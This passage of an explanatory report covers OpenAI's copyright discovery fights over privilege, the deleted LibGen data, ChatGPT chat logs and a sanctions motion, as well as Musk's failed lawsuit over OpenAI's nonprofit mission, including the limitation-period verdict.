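- In July 2025 its lawyer told Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. Five days later, OpenAI said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

OpenAI maintains that it was consistent. It says non-use was a fact that "provided the occasion" for talking to lawyers, and the reasons that came out of those talks were privileged. That distinction is possible in principle, but readers of the March 2024 letter would not have guessed it, because "due to" ordinarily means "because of". Outside counsel wrote the letters and made the objections, but Chang himself says his team answers for the result, so the department can't blame all of this on the firms it hired.

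### The Slack messages

On 1 October 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages about deleting LibGen. The relevant passage, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion*, lists ten participants, including Chang and Kwon, who was general counsel in 2022. OpenAI had withheld the messages entirely, but Wang found that the vast majority contained no request for legal advice. The only action she recorded by a lawyer was Kwon renaming the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", and she held that changing a channel's name is not privileged.

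Chang was in a channel where colleagues discussed the deletion, so he probably knew about it. The passage attributes no message to him, and there is no public evidence that he proposed, approved or advised on the deletion. But his apparent silence on Slack doesn't show that he stayed out of the decision. Lawyers led the discussions, according to Trinh, and some were oral. Any advice Chang gave would probably be in communications that are still confidential.

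The renaming is more awkward for OpenAI because it removed LibGen from the title. It may have been an attempt at concealment or ordinary discretion about a legal problem, and the title alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Wang's waiver ruling and Stein's reversal

On 24 November 2025, Wang went further and ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion, and over internal references to LibGen that it had withheld. She also told OpenAI to identify every in-house lawyer who had taken part in the discussions and make each available for two hours of questioning. This would presumably have included Chang if being in the Slack channel counted as taking part. But she rejected the authors' claim that the messages furthered a crime, partly because they came after the alleged piracy.

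OpenAI took the ruling to Stein, and Wang put off the questioning to 30 January 2026. At a hearing on 16 January, Stein said the messages might be privileged but that OpenAI's waffling was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). On 6 February he set Wang's order aside, rejecting every ground she had given for waiver (Stein, *Opinion & Order*, 2026).

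OpenAI claimed that all of its reasons were privileged. Wang had reasoned that, by that claim, "non-use" was a privileged reason and OpenAI had disclosed it. Stein answered that the phrase revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had disclosed nothing privileged.

Wang had also found that OpenAI made its privilege claims a "moving target". Stein thought OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers and had never claimed it over the statement about non-use. He thought the later wording, "no non-privileged reasons", was "inartful" and the instruction to Trinh was improper, but that neither was serious enough for OpenAI to lose the privilege. He was fairly generous to OpenAI, since it had told Wang that the authors could explore non-use as the cause and then blocked questions about the facts.

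Wang's broadest ground was that by denying wilful infringement, OpenAI had claimed to act in good faith and so put its state of mind at issue. Stein held that this was wrong in law. The authors have to prove wilfulness, and a defendant can deny it without offering evidence of what it believed. Stein seems clearly right, because under Wang's approach plaintiffs could force almost any company to choose between keeping its legal advice confidential and defending itself, simply by alleging wilful infringement.

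To get this result, OpenAI promised not to offer evidence at trial about whether it believed its conduct was legal. It can still use other facts to rebut wilfulness, but its employees can't testify that they thought the downloads were lawful. OpenAI also gave up the good-faith defence, which might have reduced damages to $200 per work but was unlikely to succeed because the company had taken books from a well-known pirate site.

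This was probably a good trade for the legal department, because it kept the lawyers' advice confidential and removed the order that they be questioned. The authors still have the Slack messages, the internal dataset names and whatever else they found in discovery.

### The users' chats

The news publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations to see how often the model repeats their articles. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its records of those conversations. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to pick out only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete.

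OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" violation of privacy, as Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports, and Altman publicly attacked the publishers' request. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended as of 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October.

Meanwhile, the two sides argued over how many chats OpenAI should hand over. By OpenAI's account, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step, but OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang ordered OpenAI to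 produce all 20 million.

OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal to Stein that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case. In a letter to Wang, the publishers had called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang thought that removing identifying details and restricting access by court order protected users well enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein agreed with her on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about government wiretaps, but he considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than in that case because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

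OpenAI's concern about privacy was reasonable, since the users had no part in the lawsuit and a conversation can identify someone even without a name. But OpenAI had itself proposed the sample of 20 million chats, and had stripped identifying details from all of them before refusing to produce them. Wang wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never meant to hand the chats over, and that neither would "bode well for OpenAI."

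When OpenAI did deliver the sample in December, an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable." A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats from before OpenAI introduced a filter against regurgitation. She put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

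### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026, the publishers made a much larger request in a motion accusing OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about what the company could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They rely mainly on Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given the court five sworn statements and testified on the company's behalf. Wang made him testify again after finding that he had been poorly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed the questioning.

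OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025, Monaco swore that OpenAI's systems could not search a large set of chats for particular content. The publishers say his April 2026 testimony contradicted both statements. OpenAI had built tools to search its training data for the publishers' articles under its Project Giraffe programme, and by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

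Some of OpenAI's statements may still have been literally true. Searching 78 million prepared conversations is easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. The publishers also knew more than their motion suggests. The word "Giraffe" appeared in a document OpenAI sent them in June 2024, and they cite Trinh's January 2025 testimony for one search of OpenAI's logs. Still, it is hard to see why OpenAI didn't volunteer the prepared conversations while the court spent months on how to create a sample. In May 2026, OpenAI said the publishers had been able to inspect them since April 2025, although it had fought a request to produce the same data.

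The accusation about deletion may be more serious, because it concerns a direct order. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting chats after 13 May 2025, including over a million that they had selected for the sample. OpenAI replaced these, and swapped another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers say the changes affected 10 per cent of the sample, but by their own figures it was closer to 9. In February 2026 Wang described compliance with her order as an "ongoing issue."

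The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats and to find that ChatGPT's output contains substantial regurgitation of their work. They also want the jury to be told of that finding and their costs to be repaid. If the court agreed, OpenAI would lose its main evidence that regurgitation is rare in real conversations. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had "lied" to the publishers, the public and the court.

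OpenAI replied in mid-August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the conduct at issue routine in heavily contested cases. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against the Times, saying it secretly deleted evidence of how its staff used OpenAI's models.

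The publishers allege that Monaco and at least one of OpenAI's outside lawyers knew the statements were inaccurate. The public version of their motion doesn't mention Chang. If true, the allegations would raise questions about how well his department supervised the outside firms, but they wouldn't show what he knew. There was no known ruling on the motion by early December 2026. The authors had also said they would file a separate motion over the deleted books.

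## How did OpenAI defeat Musk's suit over its nonprofit mission?

OpenAI won its other major case in May 2026, months before it filed its fair use briefs in New York. Elon Musk had accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business for private gain. A jury and a judge in Oakland, California, decided that he had sued too late, without deciding whether he was right about the mission.

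### From charity to company

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever were among those who founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Under its founding documents, OpenAI would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit and was not organised for anyone's private gain. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out this history in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Musk gave about $38 million, partly in quarterly payments of $5 million and partly by paying rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

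By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow," while the other founders leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk also wanted control of any for-profit company, and the others refused. That September he told them to leave or commit to the nonprofit, because he would not provide "free funding for you to create a startup." Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance.

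Brockman's private notes from that November are the most damaging documents in the case. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie." He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. The notes show that Brockman wanted a for-profit company and knew Musk might feel deceived. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan, because OpenAI didn't create its for-profit arm until 16 months later, and Altman was still looking for other ways to raise money in January 2018.

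Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns. Under the cap, investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what was left. OpenAI then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

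### Musk's theory and OpenAI's answer

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to that purpose. Musk said he gave to OpenAI on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and stay open source. If so, its leaders could not lawfully use his gifts to build a closed business that enriched them. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit obtained at his expense.

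OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion for summary judgment that no charitable trust existed and that Musk had no right to enforce one. A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for something specific, such as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk had made a general gift. It added that he had given mostly through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors legally own the money once it is donated.

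Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it, even if the money passed through such a fund. She left the dispute over Musk's conditions to be resolved at trial. Her ruling on donors could matter well beyond OpenAI, because state attorneys general do most of the policing of charities. It is also open to challenge, because she relied on the current edition of a treatise that California courts often follow, and the previous edition said such donors could not sue merely as donors.

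OpenAI also argued more broadly that its for-profit arm served the mission. In a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2026), the company said the founders could not agree on terms with Musk because giving any individual "absolute control over OpenAI" would have gone against the mission. On this account, Musk was willing to accept a for-profit company that he ran, and he objected to losing control.

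### Two suits and a countersuit

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that suit in June, according to The Verge's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk*, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. In November he expanded the complaint to 26 claims, added Microsoft as a defendant, and asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case went on.

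On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but not enough to show that he would probably win.

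OpenAI countersued in April. Two months earlier, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and its board had unanimously refused. OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its business, and said Musk had taken the price from 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel, according to IMPO's *OpenAI Countersues Elon Musk in Dispute Over ChatGPT Maker's Business Ambitions*.

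The same month, twelve former employees filed a brief against OpenAI through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They argued that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and one called Altman "a person of low integrity." Their account of what OpenAI told its staff deserves some weight because they had worked there, but it could not establish what Altman had promised Musk. California's attorney general, who can enforce charitable trusts himself, declined to join the suit. His refusal helped OpenAI, but it was not a finding that the company had kept its promises.

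On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed several claims, including false advertising and aiding and abetting fraud. Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* lists fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust among the remaining claims, and unjust enrichment also went forward. In August she rejected Musk's request to dismiss OpenAI's countersuit. The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI's allegations legally sufficient, which meant only that OpenAI could try to prove them.

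### The subpoenas to critics

OpenAI also used the case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena. It sought his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's suit as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, objected to a similarly broad demand.

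Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring, and said OpenAI wanted to know who was behind such groups. That is a fair reason to ask Encode about its funding and its contacts with Musk, but a poor one to ask for an advocate's messages to legislators. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great." Chang's role in the subpoenas, if any, is not public.

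### The October 2025 restructuring

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up a plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. That October it completed a restructuring that turned the business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a 26 per cent stake. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

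This helped both sides' arguments. Bloomberg Law put OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion that month, which made the Foundation's stake worth about $130 billion, more than 3,000 times what Musk had given. OpenAI could say that no charity relying on donations would have become so rich. Musk could reply that the nonprofit's stake had fallen from the whole enterprise to about a quarter of it.

The restructuring also made Musk's request harder to grant, because he had first asked the court to stop a plan and now needed it to undo a completed transaction.

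### The trial

Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI summary judgment in January 2026 because too many facts were in dispute. In April she split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Days before the trial began, Musk dropped his fraud claims to "streamline" the case (Fortune, 2026). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against the OpenAI defendants, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

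Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the for-profit structure. He also sought money for OpenAI's charitable arm, up to $134 billion in April and about $150 billion by the verdict. Musk planned to give the money away, but when his lawyer Steven Molo told jurors "we are not asking for money", Gonzalez Rogers told Molo to retract the statement or drop the claim for billions, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

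Musk testified over three days and argued that "it's not OK to steal a charity." William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, asked whether he had backed away from his funding commitment. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk was visibly irritated and called some of the questions "unfair." Altman told the jury that the founders thought no single person should control AGI. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman also said Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI by launching a competitor and trying to poach its staff.

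Musk's side attacked Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had deceived senior leaders and was "creating chaos", according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. But she still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and her evidence concerned events long after Musk left. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments in OpenAI broke any commitment.

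Savitt told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that Musk was the only witness to testify that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises in 2017 and 2018. He may be right about the witnesses, but his account omits Brockman's notes. Gonzalez Rogers had written in January that those notes could be read as showing intent to deceive.

Savitt and Sarah Eddy, both of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, tried the case for OpenAI with lawyers from Morrison & Foerster, which also worked on the copyright suits. Russell Cohen and Jay Jurata of Dechert represented Microsoft, and Marc Toberoff worked with Molo for Musk. Bloomberg Law credits Chang with charting OpenAI's legal strategy through the lawsuits and the restructuring, but no known source links him to a particular decision in Musk's case. Eddy said only that her firm's litigators had a longstanding relationship with OpenAI.

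### Why Musk was too late

A statute of limitations is the legal deadline for bringing a claim, after which it fails whatever its merits. In California the clock for claims like Musk's can start late, on the day the claimant discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. The question for the jury was therefore what Musk knew, or ought to have known, before each cut-off date. The American Bazaar gives the three dates:

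| Claim | Defendants | Filed | Time limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the Foundation | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same, plus OpenAI Group PBC | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

OpenAI had good evidence that Musk knew enough by then. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, but when the press covered the new company, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, Musk posted that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Cohen ended Microsoft's closing argument by telling jurors to remember that tweet.

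Musk said OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he learned how much only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. His argument had some basis. Altman had told Musk in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously rejected it in less than two hours. Their conclusion seems reasonable, because a person can be on notice of a wrong before knowing its full extent, and by 2020 Musk was publicly complaining that OpenAI was neither open nor independent. Keeping the state suit alive would probably not have saved his case, because the cut-off three years before February 2024 would have been February 2021, five months after the tweet.

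The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed with it. Associated Press (2026) reported that she accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims that day. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* said a written ruling would follow.

### What the verdict left open

Once jurors found that Musk had filed the first two claims too late, the verdict form required them to skip the remaining questions, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a trust, or whether Musk's own conduct, such as hiring away OpenAI's staff, should have barred him from winning.

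Both sides overstated the verdict. Savitt said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it", as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports. The jury had endorsed neither claim. Savitt had slightly better grounds, since the evidence that Musk knew about the for-profit plans also suggests he once accepted some version of them. The attorney general was not a party, so the verdict doesn't prevent him from reaching his own view.

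Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle because timing is a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), law professor Shari Diamond said that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore have to challenge the judge's own decision.

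Musk also needed permission to appeal immediately, because part of the case was unfinished. By 22 May he had asked for it and OpenAI had opposed the request. The antitrust claims that he and his AI company xAI had brought against OpenAI were still pending, as were OpenAI's motion to dismiss them and its countersuit against Musk for unfair competition and interfering with its business. No later ruling on any of these was known by early December 2026.

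xAI had also sued OpenAI separately for stealing trade secrets, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. She did not let xAI amend its complaint again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.
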